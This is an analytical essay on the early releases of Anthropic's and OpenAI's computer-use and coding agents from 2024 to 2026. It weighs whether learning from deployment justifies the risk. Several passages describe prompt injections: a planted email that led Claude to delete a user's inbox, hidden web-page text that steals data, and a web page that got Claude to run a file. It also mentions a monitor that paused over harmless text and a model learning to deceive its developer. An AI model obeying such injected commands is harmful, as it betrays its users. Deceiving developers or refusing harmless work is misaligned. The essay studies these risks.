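# Releasing AI Agents Early in Order to Learn About Their Risks: Computer-Use and Coding Agents, 2024 to 2026

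## How computer-use and coding agents work, and how they came to be released

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses again. Between October 2024 and March 2026, two American companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), released a series of agents that operate ordinary software or write and run computer code. The early agents made a lot of mistakes, as both companies said at the time. For several releases, the companies also argued that releasing early was safer because they could face the dangers while the systems were still weak or had few users. They released the other agents simply as products, without making this argument.

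### The agent loop

Computer use is an agent's operation of ordinary software through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for software developers, takes as its example a very small task: save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The developer's program sends the model this request along with a list of the actions on offer, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a given point, typing or scrolling. The model has no direct connection to the computer. It can only send back a message that requests an action, and the program does the rest. The exchange goes roughly like this:

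1. The model requests a screenshot. The program takes one and returns the image.
2. The model requests a left click at a point 512 pixels across the screen and 742 down, to open the web browser, and then another screenshot.
3. The program performs the click and returns a picture of the new screen.
4. The model requests a click near the top of the screen, the typed words "pictures of cats", and a further screenshot.
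5. The rounds continue until the model replies without requesting any action, which the program treats as the end of the task. The developer also sets a maximum number of rounds, so that a stuck agent does not run up costs for ever.

Every action passes through the developer's program, so that program is a natural place for a safety check, such as having a person approve a purchase. The check has to come before each action rather than once per message, because Claude can now request several actions in a single message, and one message may be enough to complete a purchase.

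To click in the right place, the model has to work out how many pixels to move the cursor. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, published with the first release, describes training Claude to do this on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access for safety reasons. The skill carried over to other software faster than the researchers expected, but Claude was still clumsy. It saw the screen as a series of still pictures, so it could miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between two of them. While Anthropic was filming its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it left a coding task and began browsing photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

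Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark that measures how often an agent completes tasks on a real desktop computer, indicate how weak these systems were. Claude scored 14.9% at its release in October 2024. Three months later, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported 38.1% for the company's own model and 72.4% for humans. OpenAI's model works by the same loop, which the company divides into perception, reasoning and action.

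### Coding agents

A coding agent runs the loop on text instead of pictures. It can read a file, edit a file or run a command, and it gets back the command's output, including any error message. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *56 posts tagged “ai-agents”*, described how this works in practice. A person sets a clear task. The agent writes some code, runs it, reads the result, fixes any errors, and tries again until it reaches something like "done" or gets stuck. The person then reviews the work, usually finds it isn't good enough, and sends the agent back with better instructions.

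For one of his own tasks, Willison asked the agent to remove stray formatting marks from the social media previews of blog posts. The agent worked for 4 minutes and 12 seconds, edited two template files and added a test, which passed.

These models work much better with text than with pixels. OpenAI reported in its *Operator System Card* (2025) that its computer-use agent created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, against 86% for GPT-4o, the general model underneath it. OpenAI attributed the agent's trouble with such tasks to its use of screenshots and the cursor. The agent would get a character wrong when reading a long random string off the screen, though it could have copied and pasted the string.

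Where a coding agent runs also affects how much damage a bad command can do. Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, works from the developer's terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. It can edit files, run tests and send finished code to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. OpenAI's Codex CLI also runs in the terminal, as Willison (2025) noted on the day it came out. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes a cloud version that runs each task in its own isolated container on remote machines, with the user's code inside and the internet switched off. A bad command there damages a copy of the code rather than the original, which an agent running on the programmer's own machine can damage. Some users also turn off safeguards. One developer whose methods Willison reported on runs Claude Code with the option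 "--dangerously-skip-permissions", which lets it act without asking for approval.

The two kinds of agent have since become harder to tell apart. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, has a visual browser, a text browser and a terminal, and switches among them during a task.

### Why acting differs from answering

Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which has no effect until somebody acts on it, an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone notices. Before releasing Operator, its first computer-use agent, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected users to set, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious: an email to the wrong person, two cases of labels stripped from emails in bulk, a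 reminder to take medicine on the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order.

None of these mistakes is a catastrophe, but one task in twenty is a lot for an agent that handles people's mail and money. OpenAI's main remedy was to train the model to ask for confirmation before steps such as sending an email, which it estimated removed about 90% of the risk from mistakes. On a test set of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists further safeguards. For example, the user takes over the browser to enter passwords and card details, and the agent requires close supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

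Another difference has proved harder to deal with. An agent reads material written by strangers while holding the user's access. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which staff planted an email claiming that messages in the inbox needed to be deleted for security reasons. Claude read the email while processing the inbox and deleted the user's messages without asking. This was a prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly obeys instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that it reads. With new defences, Claude treated the same email as a likely phishing attempt and left the inbox alone.

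The weakness comes from the loop, because the contents of a web page return to the model in the same conversation as the user's request, and nothing in the text proves who wrote it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes how a command hidden in the invisible parts of a web page could trick the agent into sending private data to an attacker.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An email assistant has all three by design. Codex ran in a sealed container with the internet off, so it had very little ability to communicate with the outside. OpenAI gave its Atlas browser, described in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a logged-out mode that reduces the private data the agent can reach. Both restrictions make the agent less useful, because it can do less with less access.

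Two years later, Claude still sometimes follows commands it finds in content, even when they conflict with the user's instructions, according to Anthropic's current guide for developers. Anthropic now trains the model to resist such commands and uses classifiers (small programs that sort text or images) to separate suspicious from harmless content in what comes back from the screen. It still advises developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

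### How developers test and grade agents

Developers usually publish a system card with a major release, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. Operator's card divides the risks into harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and hostile websites. It also grades the model from "low" to "critical" on a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's rule at the time was to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and Operator met that requirement.

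Much of the evidence in such cards comes from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. For Operator, OpenAI's own staff first attacked a version with no safeguards. The company then added safeguards and invited outside testers from twenty countries to get around them. Agents are awkward to test this way. Operator was connected to the live internet, so OpenAI told the outside testers to avoid tasks that could do real harm, and some of them used mock websites and fake emails instead. OpenAI conceded that the findings might therefore miss the worst real-world risks, and gave this as a reason to start with a small group of real users.

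Anthropic rates its models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale in its Responsible Scaling Policy that ties the protections a model requires to its dangerous capabilities. In October 2024, the version of Claude with computer use was at ASL-2. Anthropic associated ASL-3 and ASL-4 with models that present catastrophic risks, and it preferred to introduce computer use before its models reached those levels.

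### The releases

Two terms appear repeatedly in the announcements. A research preview is a release that the developer labels experimental, usually for a limited group of users. Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing systems in stages and using what it observes at each stage to improve the next.

Over these eighteen months, the agents gained increasingly direct access to their users' data. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) offered developers a capability to build on and advised them to begin with low-risk tasks. Operator used its own remote browser, while Claude for Chrome, whose rollout Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) records, worked inside the user's existing browser. By March 2026, subscribers could let Claude operate the applications and files on their Macs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s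 Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (2026).

The coding agents were released separately. Claude Code came out on 24 February 2025, and Willison (2025) wrote about the launch that day in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic was admitting a limited number of users, first come, first served. OpenAI released two products named Codex, a month apart. The first, Codex CLI, was open source, so anyone could download and alter its code. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, described it as OpenAI's first significant open-source tool since 2019.

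Pro, Plus, Team, Business, Enterprise and Max in the table are paid subscriptions.

| Date | Release | Access at launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Public beta for developers, through Anthropic, Amazon and Google | Anthropic |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Research preview for Pro users in the United States | OpenAI |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Limited research preview, first come, first served | Willison; SiliconANGLE |
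| 16 April 2025 | Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Open source | Kahn; Willison |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex, cloud version (OpenAI) | Research preview for Pro, Business and Enterprise users; internet off during tasks | OpenAI |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Pro, Plus and Team users, with monthly message limits; not yet in the European Economic Area or Switzerland | OpenAI |
| 26 August 2025 | Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | Research preview for 1,000 Max users, with a waiting list | Anthropic |
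| 21 October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | Browser for Mac users worldwide; agent mode in preview for Plus, Pro and Business users | OpenAI |
| 23 March 2026 | Claude's control of users' own desktops (Anthropic) | Research preview for Pro and Max users, Mac only; Claude asks before it touches a new application | SiliconANGLE |

The term "research preview" has been used for releases of very different sizes. The Claude for Chrome preview covered a thousand people, while the Codex preview covered every Pro, Business and Enterprise customer worldwide. Anthropic's first release was a public beta with no cap on the number of developers.

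Releases that started small seldom stayed small for long. Anthropic expanded Claude for Chrome from 1,000 users to 10,000 in three weeks, and to all its paying subscribers by 18 December 2025, less than four months after launch. OpenAI opened Operator's model to selected outside developers in March 2025. In July it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which Enterprise and education customers received on 8 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). The newer agent had more tools and more users, and OpenAI acknowledged that its overall risk was higher than Operator's despite the added safeguards. The strictest limit on the cloud version of Codex was its lack of internet access, but from 3 June 2025, eighteen days after launch, users could turn that access on.

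OpenAI later withdrew Atlas as a separate product, as it had done with Operator. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* (2026) gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. OpenAI was keeping the browsing agent but moving it into its ChatGPT desktop application, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026).

Whether it was wise to release these agents so early depends on three questions. What did the developers learn, and could they have learned it without a release? What harm did the agents do, or help people do, in the meantime? Did the releases make rivals move faster?

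## What the developers said when they released them

Anthropic and OpenAI advertised their agents in the same documents where they explained why they were releasing them early. Those documents are good evidence of what each company intended and promised, and of which dangers it already knew about. It is hard to infer motive from them, because a company that only wanted to sell a product could write the same paragraphs about safety. They also contain almost no results, because the companies wrote most of them before the public had used the agents.

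The developers' reasons for releasing agents early changed from release to release. In October 2024, Anthropic argued that it was better to start releasing them while the models were weak. In its documents for Operator, OpenAI focused on what testing could miss. By August 2025, Anthropic was also citing its competitors as a reason.

### Better now than later

In two short paragraphs arguing for the release of computer use, Anthropic wrote that it mainly makes it easier for a model to apply its existing cognitive skills and does little to increase them. The company therefore worried mostly about present-day harms. In its product announcement the same day, it named spam, misinformation and fraud.

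Claude still needed only ASL-2 protections, but a future model might need more, and computer use could make that model's dangers worse. So Anthropic judged it "likely better" to introduce computer use now and begin dealing with the safety problems than to first add it to a model with much more serious risks.

I think this argument is sensible, but it covers only two options: releasing computer use now in a weak model, or adding it later to a dangerous one. Anthropic could also have built the skill in 2024, tested it for a year with its own staff and attackers it hired, and then released it. That too would have avoided putting an untried skill into a dangerous model. To justify preferring a public beta, Anthropic also had to claim that outside users would teach it things its own tests could not. In October 2024 it made this claim only in passing, when it wrote that initial deployments would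 help it understand more capable systems. The argument also holds only if somebody will eventually give powerful models control of computers.

Anthropic took precautions even though the stakes were low. The launch came two weeks before the US elections, so the company monitored for election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested the model before release.

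### What only real use can teach

OpenAI said its red-teaming of Operator had left gaps because testers could not risk real harm on the live internet. It reasoned that a small preview would let it watch real use closely and strengthen its safeguards before a broader release. The company expected attackers to invent new prompt injections. It also admitted that many of its defences relied on machine-learning models, and that nobody yet knew how to make such models reliably resistant to attack.

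OpenAI also gave a longer-term reason, writing that feedback from the preview would help it refine its safety measures as it prepared for a future in which people use agents more and more. These reasons explain why a small release is safer than a large one, but OpenAI did not argue that it was safer than waiting.

Anthropic made the fullest case for releasing agents early in *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, ten months after its first release. The company wrote that internal testing cannot reproduce what people ask for when they browse, which sites they visit, or how malicious content appears in practice. It said it would use what it learned from 1,000 users to improve its classifiers, train its models to recognise new attacks, and design better permission controls. It asked for volunteers who were comfortable letting Claude act for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical.

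Keeping the group of users small limits the harm but makes it harder for the developer to learn about attackers. A thousand people can quickly show a developer how an agent misreads ordinary websites, but they are less likely to run into real attacks, because criminals have little reason to write attacks for a product that almost nobody uses.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important to "begin learning from contact with reality", The Decoder reported. He said that OpenAI did not know exactly what the effects would be, and that attackers might trick agents in ways the company could not predict. He recommended giving the agent only the access each task required. PC Gamer quoted his advice against high-stakes uses until OpenAI had had a chance to "study and improve it in the wild", and remarked that the company seemed content to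 let its users find out how large the dangers were. The Decoder added that the user would be responsible if something went wrong.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company treated the agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability and turned on the matching safeguards. This was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. But the classification meant OpenAI could not easily have made Anthropic's argument about weak models.

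### Others are doing it anyway

When Anthropic announced the Chrome pilot, it called browser-using AI "inevitable" because so much work happens in browsers that an agent able to click and fill in forms would be much more helpful. It added that other browser agents were already appearing, which made the safety work urgent. Other agents were indeed appearing, and SiliconANGLE (2025) listed Perplexity's Comet browser, Google's Gemini for Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot for Edge among the capabilities that Anthropic was following.

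Anthropic could not have pointed to competitors' agents to justify its release in October 2024, when it advertised Claude as the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta. It could only have said that others would soon release their own. Anthropic also promised to share what it learned from the Chrome pilot with anyone building a browser agent on Anthropic's platform. This promise covers its own customers, so it does less for people who use a rival's agent.

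### What each reason predicts

Each of these reasons implies a prediction that later evidence could contradict. The predictions below follow fairly directly from what the companies wrote, though the companies did not state them explicitly.

| Reason for releasing early | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes are low now | Agents built on ASL-2 models do mostly minor harm, and the developer fixes the main weaknesses before its models need ASL-3 protections | Serious harm from the early agents, or the same weaknesses in much stronger models |
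| Only real use can teach some lessons | Developers report attacks or failures that they first saw in use and had missed in tests | The important discoveries come from staff and hired testers, who did not need a release |
| The lessons will protect later models | Attacks succeed less often from one release to the next, even when attackers change their methods, and developers can trace part of the gain to real use | Progress only against old attacks, or progress that comes entirely from laboratory work |
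| Rivals are shipping anyway | Rivals would have released similar agents at about the same time regardless | Rivals bring launches forward or copy designs in response |

The claim about real use is the hardest of these to check, because a developer may publish little of what it learns. OpenAI left details of attacks and fixes out of the ChatGPT agent system card to avoid helping attackers. That is a fair reason, but outsiders then have to trust OpenAI about what it learned.

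One small lesson from real use became public three days after Operator's launch, when the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage shared a screenshot, which Willison republished, of the agent refusing to continue a task. Operator's safety monitor had flagged the words "I can assist with any user request" on the screen as a possible attack and paused. The user had typed them as a meme caption. The bug is trivial, but a tester looking for dangerous websites could easily miss it.

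The prediction about later safeguards also may not always hold, because a new product's safeguards can be weaker than an older one's. In one of OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent resisted attempts to steal data less often than the last version of Operator had.

### Promises about wider access

Both companies loosely tied wider access to safety. OpenAI planned to offer Operator to Plus, Team and Enterprise users once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale", and promised in the system card to expand slowly. It named no test result to justify this confidence. It also planned to offer the underlying model to outside developers "soon". It acknowledged that this would let the model control whole computers, not just browsers, and so open new routes of attack.

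In May 2025, four months into Operator's preview, OpenAI (2025) replaced the agent's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. It kept the same layers of protection and gave the new model extra safety training for computer use, but the lessons from the first four months were about the earlier model.

In October 2024, Anthropic promised that its researchers would work with its safety teams "at every stage" so that new abilities came with appropriate safety measures. Anthropic decides what is appropriate, so outsiders would find it hard to show that it had broken this promise.

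With the Chrome pilot, Anthropic came closer to setting a real condition for wider release. It wrote that some vulnerabilities remained to be fixed before general release, and that it wanted to get the attack success rate "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. It did not specify a target rate. At launch, attacks succeeded in 11.2% of test cases with safeguards on. When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, it referred readers to a separate post on its defences and the lessons of the pilot. In December it extended access to all paid plans, citing "months of real-world testing" but giving no attack success rate. The December notice also advertised a link to Claude Code, the feature users had requested most.

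Learning from deployment can also lead a developer to relax its safeguards. ChatGPT agent launched with its memory switched off, tight limits on what its terminal could fetch from the internet, and a "watch mode" that paused work on sensitive sites when the user looked away. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit all of these, and that its decision on watch mode would depend partly on what it learned from deployment. In the launch post, it said it would keep adjusting how much user oversight the agent required, to make it more useful while keeping it safe. Relaxing restrictions is reasonable if they turn out to be unnecessary, but it means that a developer who promises to learn from real use is not necessarily promising more caution.

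### Claude Code, Codex and the desktop

Anthropic said it wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding, so that it could improve future models. It did not present learning about risk as a reason for releasing Claude Code. In the following weeks, it planned to make tool use more reliable, support long-running commands and improve the display. The same announcement mentions prompt injection in a passage on safety, but that passage is about the new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

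Codex is almost as clear a case. OpenAI's launch post had one sentence on iterative deployment and was mostly about productivity. The lesson OpenAI shared from early testers was to give several agents well-defined tasks at once. To make the release safer, OpenAI trained Codex to refuse requests for malicious software and kept it off the internet at launch.

In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, which lets non-programmers give Claude a folder on their computer to read, edit and reorganise. According to Anthropic's *Cowork*, the company released it early to learn what people would use it for and how they thought it could be better. Anthropic warned that Claude might misread an instruction and could delete files if told to, and called agent safety "still an active area of development". It also said it would look for more ways to make Cowork safer as it learned. The main purpose of the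 early release was therefore to learn what customers wanted. Anthropic extended access to Pro subscribers on 16 January and to Team and Enterprise customers a week later.

Anthropic used nearly the same reasoning for the desktop release in March 2026. It wrote in *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) that it was sharing the feature early to learn "where it works and where it falls short". This could include learning about risk, since a security failure is one way of falling short. But Anthropic did not mention low stakes or ASL levels, and its examples of shortcomings were complex tasks that need a second try and the slowness of working through a screen.

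This is a weak argument for a release that gave Claude so much access. Users could assign it a task by phone and leave it to work alone on their home computer. To protect them, Anthropic scanned the model's internal activity for signs of prompt injection, blocked some applications by default, and advised users to keep sensitive data away from Claude. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026), Windows users got the feature on 3 April, eleven days after the Mac launch.

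Claude Code, Codex, Cowork and desktop control were mainly product releases with safeguards. The companies made a real safety argument for releasing the first computer-use beta, Operator and the Chrome pilot. ChatGPT agent is in between, since Altman talked about learning from reality but OpenAI's launch post was mostly about usefulness.

### The money

Even the releases with a safety argument were commercial. OpenAI presented Operator as a benefit to companies that want "higher rates of conversion", meaning that more of their visitors buy something. It was working with DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, Priceline, StubHub, Thumbtack and Uber, and Instacart's chief product officer praised Operator in the launch post. Anthropic named six companies, including DoorDash, that were already trying computer use in October 2024.

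Price also limited access. Operator's first users paid $200 a month, as Willison noted, and the Chrome pilot was for subscribers who paid $100 or $200. A high price limits harm by keeping the number of users down, but it doesn't select people who are good at spotting an attack. Anthropic called its pilot users "trusted", but it described only a waiting list for its most expensive consumer plan and a request that people with sensitive set-ups not take part.

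Competition also gave developers good reasons to release early, whether or not they learned anything about safety. When Claude Code came out, the NZ Herald reported that AI companies were releasing products quickly and that rivals soon reproduced each innovation, often more cheaply, which raised doubts about whether the huge investments would pay off. Mboizi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage* that by August 2026, Anthropic was selling computer use to enterprises as ready for production.

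The companies' commercial motive doesn't make their safety arguments wrong. Records of how people use an agent can improve both its safeguards and its abilities, and OpenAI said it wanted feedback for both. But the companies should get less benefit of the doubt for deciding against longer private testing, because it would have delayed revenue. Neither company explained in its launch documents how much it could have learned from such testing.

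### First reactions

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found Anthropic's position in October 2024 reasonable. He argued that a sufficiently advanced model was always going to be able to use a computer if someone gave it permission, so people needed to prepare for that. He added a reason Anthropic had not given, which was that a public release might convince some of the many people who will never believe an AI can do something until it does it.

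Mowshowitz found the idea of letting a language model use a computer exciting and terrifying, and thought it odd that Anthropic, of all companies, had gone first. He expected spammers and hackers to try the tool, but this worried him only mildly. As a potential user, he was most afraid of prompt injection.

Willison (2024) had the same fear and drew a harsher conclusion. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, Willison tried the tool on launch day and saw "very obvious safety and security concerns", which Anthropic itself had flagged in a big red box in the documentation. Willison later added that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got Claude to download and launch a file simply by putting the request on a web page. When OpenAI released Operator, Willison was sceptical of its defences and expected many new attacks to succeed once more people began to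 explore it.

Two days before Anthropic announced the Chrome pilot, Willison wrote that he strongly expected the idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. The pilot did not change his mind, though he called Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen and credited the company for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. He considered an 11.2% success rate for attackers catastrophic. That figure came from a mode Anthropic did not recommend, in which Claude acts without asking. By default, Claude asks the user before risky actions such as purchases. This did not reassure Willison, who doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about these risks.

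Willison does not object to every agent with an internet connection. When OpenAI let Codex go online in June 2025, it told users to allow only the sites and types of request they needed and to check the agent's work. Willison thought this advice looked sensible. A programmer can list the few sites a coding task requires, but a similar limit would make a browser agent less useful, because people use it to go almost anywhere, often while logged in to their accounts.

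Mowshowitz asked whether it was better to face the problem now or later. Facing it now is better if developers can use what they learn to fix it, but Willison doubted that they could fix it at all for agents that browse freely. If he is right, developers can still learn from an early release how bad the problem is, though that won't make the next browser agent safe to use.

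## The theory: when learning from an early release is worth its costs

Facing a problem early helps only if people learn something they can use later, and if the value of learning it outweighs the downsides. OpenAI had committed to early release by February 2023, twenty months before Anthropic released the first of these agents. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that it had to keep deploying and learning from less powerful versions of the technology to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

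### The argument in four premises

OpenAI expected gradual release to show developers how their systems behave in the world, which mattered because most expert predictions about AI had so far been wrong. The company also expected it to give everyone else time to see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were fairly low.

The agent launches relied mostly on the first benefit, which needs four premises:

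1. The system has flaws that laboratory tests miss.
2. Releasing the system while it is weak reveals those flaws cheaply.
3. The lessons carry over to stronger systems.
4. The developer acts on the lessons in time.

All four are plausible, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. If hired testers would have found the same flaws, the developer didn't need the release to learn about them. And if the developer learns that a safeguard is poor but expands access anyway, learning about it doesn't protect anyone.

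OpenAI defended the third premise two years later in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it at first withheld even GPT-2, an early language model, out of caution. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, OpenAI argued, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

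Even if a model's abilities improve smoothly, new kinds of failure may appear suddenly. A model could get steadily better at planning and still go from hopeless at deceiving its developer to fairly good at it between one release and the next.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, pointed out that the argument doesn't support releasing systems as fast as possible. A company that wanted gradual adjustment would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. I think Alexander's point is correct as far as it goes, because the four premises give a reason to release a weak system but not to follow it quickly with a stronger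 one.

### What an early release costs

OpenAI's 2023 statement said that releases could empower malicious actors, disrupt society and the economy, and accelerate an unsafe race. The company said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between these risks and the benefits of release shifted, but it didn't say how it would recognise such a shift.

Direct harm to users and bystanders is the easiest of these downsides to limit, because a developer can admit few people and restrict what the agent can do. It is much harder to stop a release from helping rivals. A working product shows competitors that the idea is feasible and that customers want it, and gives them a design to copy.

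Success also draws money into the whole field. Alexander called this "burning timeline", or using up the years left to make powerful AI safe. Even a harmless chatbot can do this if it makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. He noted that forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. He suspected they had overreacted.

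The last drawback of an early release is that customers come to depend on the agent. Once a company has reorganised its work around an agent, its managers will resist losing it, even if it turns out to be dangerous. This weakens the fourth premise, because the developer loses more from every restriction it adds once customers rely on the agent.

### Christiano's case for openness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped start the model-testing group ARC Evals, thought people worried too much about speeding up AI development. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) defended publishing what agents can and cannot do, along with test tasks, results and even small design improvements, although this might attract investment. He argued that developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions, and that governments respond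 mainly to what AI can demonstrably do. He believed realistic gains in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing this information were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster development.

Part of Christiano's reasoning was that speeding up AI progress now can slow it later. If companies invest little in agents while they spend billions on bigger models, easy improvements to agents accumulate, and somebody will eventually make them all at once, when models are more dangerous. Making them early leaves fewer to make then. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to figures anywhere from zero to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers will then have the relevant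 systems to study. By these guesses, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now, which fits his description of himself as ambivalent about speeding agents up.

Alexander considered similar arguments and doubted them. Giving up time now is worthwhile only if it gains time later, if the later time is worth much more than the time given up, and if companies and governments then use it well. Companies that sped up to gain a lead had not kept it. OpenAI caught up with DeepMind, and others had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's.

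Christiano also thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because the agents of 2023 worked through steps that a person could read and judge. A reader who replied to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* disagreed. This reader expected developers to train agents end to end by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for results, so much of the reasoning would happen inside the model, where people couldn't read it. The reader still agreed that sharing information was good overall.

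Christiano was defending disclosure, and a developer can publish its test results and describe its agent's failures without releasing the agent. Christiano was hesitant about deliberately accelerating agents for the sake of safety, and said he would strongly discourage anyone from pursuing it. So his argument supports a release only to the extent that outsiders learn something from using an agent that they wouldn't learn from reading about it.

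### Two economic models of learning about harm

Economists have studied the same choice more formally, and two well-known models lead to nearly opposite advice. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people discover it as time passes, whether or not they use the technology.

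Gans's model has two periods. In the first, society chooses the share x of possible uses in which to adopt AI. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The chance that it is harmful is p. If it is, a warning arrives before the second period with probability x, so the chance of a warning rises from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption. The second period is weighted by a factor w, which is slightly less than one.

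Suppose first that society can reverse its decision. Full adoption is then worth b − pd in the first period and w(1 − p)b in the second, because society keeps the technology only if no warning came. The total is positive when p is below (1 + w)b / (d + wb). (The conference manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its own payoffs.) With a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and w at 0.9, a society that could learn nothing should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. A society that can learn should adopt if the chance is below about 39%. Between those two thresholds, it accepts an expected loss in the first period to get the information.

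If society can't reverse adoption, going all in is a poor way to learn, because the warning arrives when there is nothing left to save. The expected payoff becomes

(x + w)(b − pd) + wp(d − b) · x(1 − x).

The second term is the value of learning. A warning comes with probability px and protects the share 1 − x that has not yet adopted. This value is zero when no one or everyone has adopted, and it is highest when half have.

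Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy whose sectors switch, one after another, to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. A disaster may reveal that the technology has very harmful uses, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning. As long as no disaster occurs, society's estimate p of the probability that one is coming falls at the rate λp(1 − p), where λ sets how soon a disaster would arrive if one were coming. This rate doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so early adopters take a risk without helping society learn whether a disaster is coming.

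In their illustration, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years, the estimated chance has fallen only to about 8%. The best adoption path therefore starts slowly and speeds up, reaching full adoption in about 40 years. It takes almost 60 years if the new technology improves faster, because in their model the damage grows with the technology's abilities. This complicates the argument that agents were safe to release because they were weak, since they were also improving quickly.

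Gans translated their assumption into his own framework by supposing that a laboratory detects a real danger with a fixed probability, however many people use the technology. Putting the same illustrative numbers into both versions, with a laboratory that catches half of real dangers, gives these levels of adoption for the first period:

| How society learns | Can it reverse adoption? | Best adoption if harm is 20% likely | Best adoption if harm is 26% likely |
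|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| By using the technology | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using the technology | No | 69% | 47% |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No | 0% | 0% |

The benefits and damages are the same in every row. With irreversible adoption and a 20% chance of harm, the best level of adoption falls from 69% to zero solely because society can learn in the laboratory instead of only through use. Irreversibility makes an optimistic society more cautious in both versions. But even when adoption is irreversible, a pessimistic society that can learn only through use should still try the technology on a fairly large scale.

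### Which assumptions fit agents

Neither model fits agents neatly. Gans thinks laboratory learning works well where laboratory conditions resemble real ones, and badly where harm depends on how many people change their behaviour in response. By that standard, a hired attacker can test in private whether hidden text on a web page will hijack an agent, but private tests can't easily reveal what millions of people will ask the agent to do, or how carelessly they will approve its requests.

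An early release is also only partly reversible. A company can switch off an agent that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did when it retired Operator. It can't recall an open-source program that people have downloaded, retrieve private data that an attacker has copied, or undo what competitors learned from seeing a product sell well. A developer can therefore believe a release is reversible when its most serious consequences are permanent.

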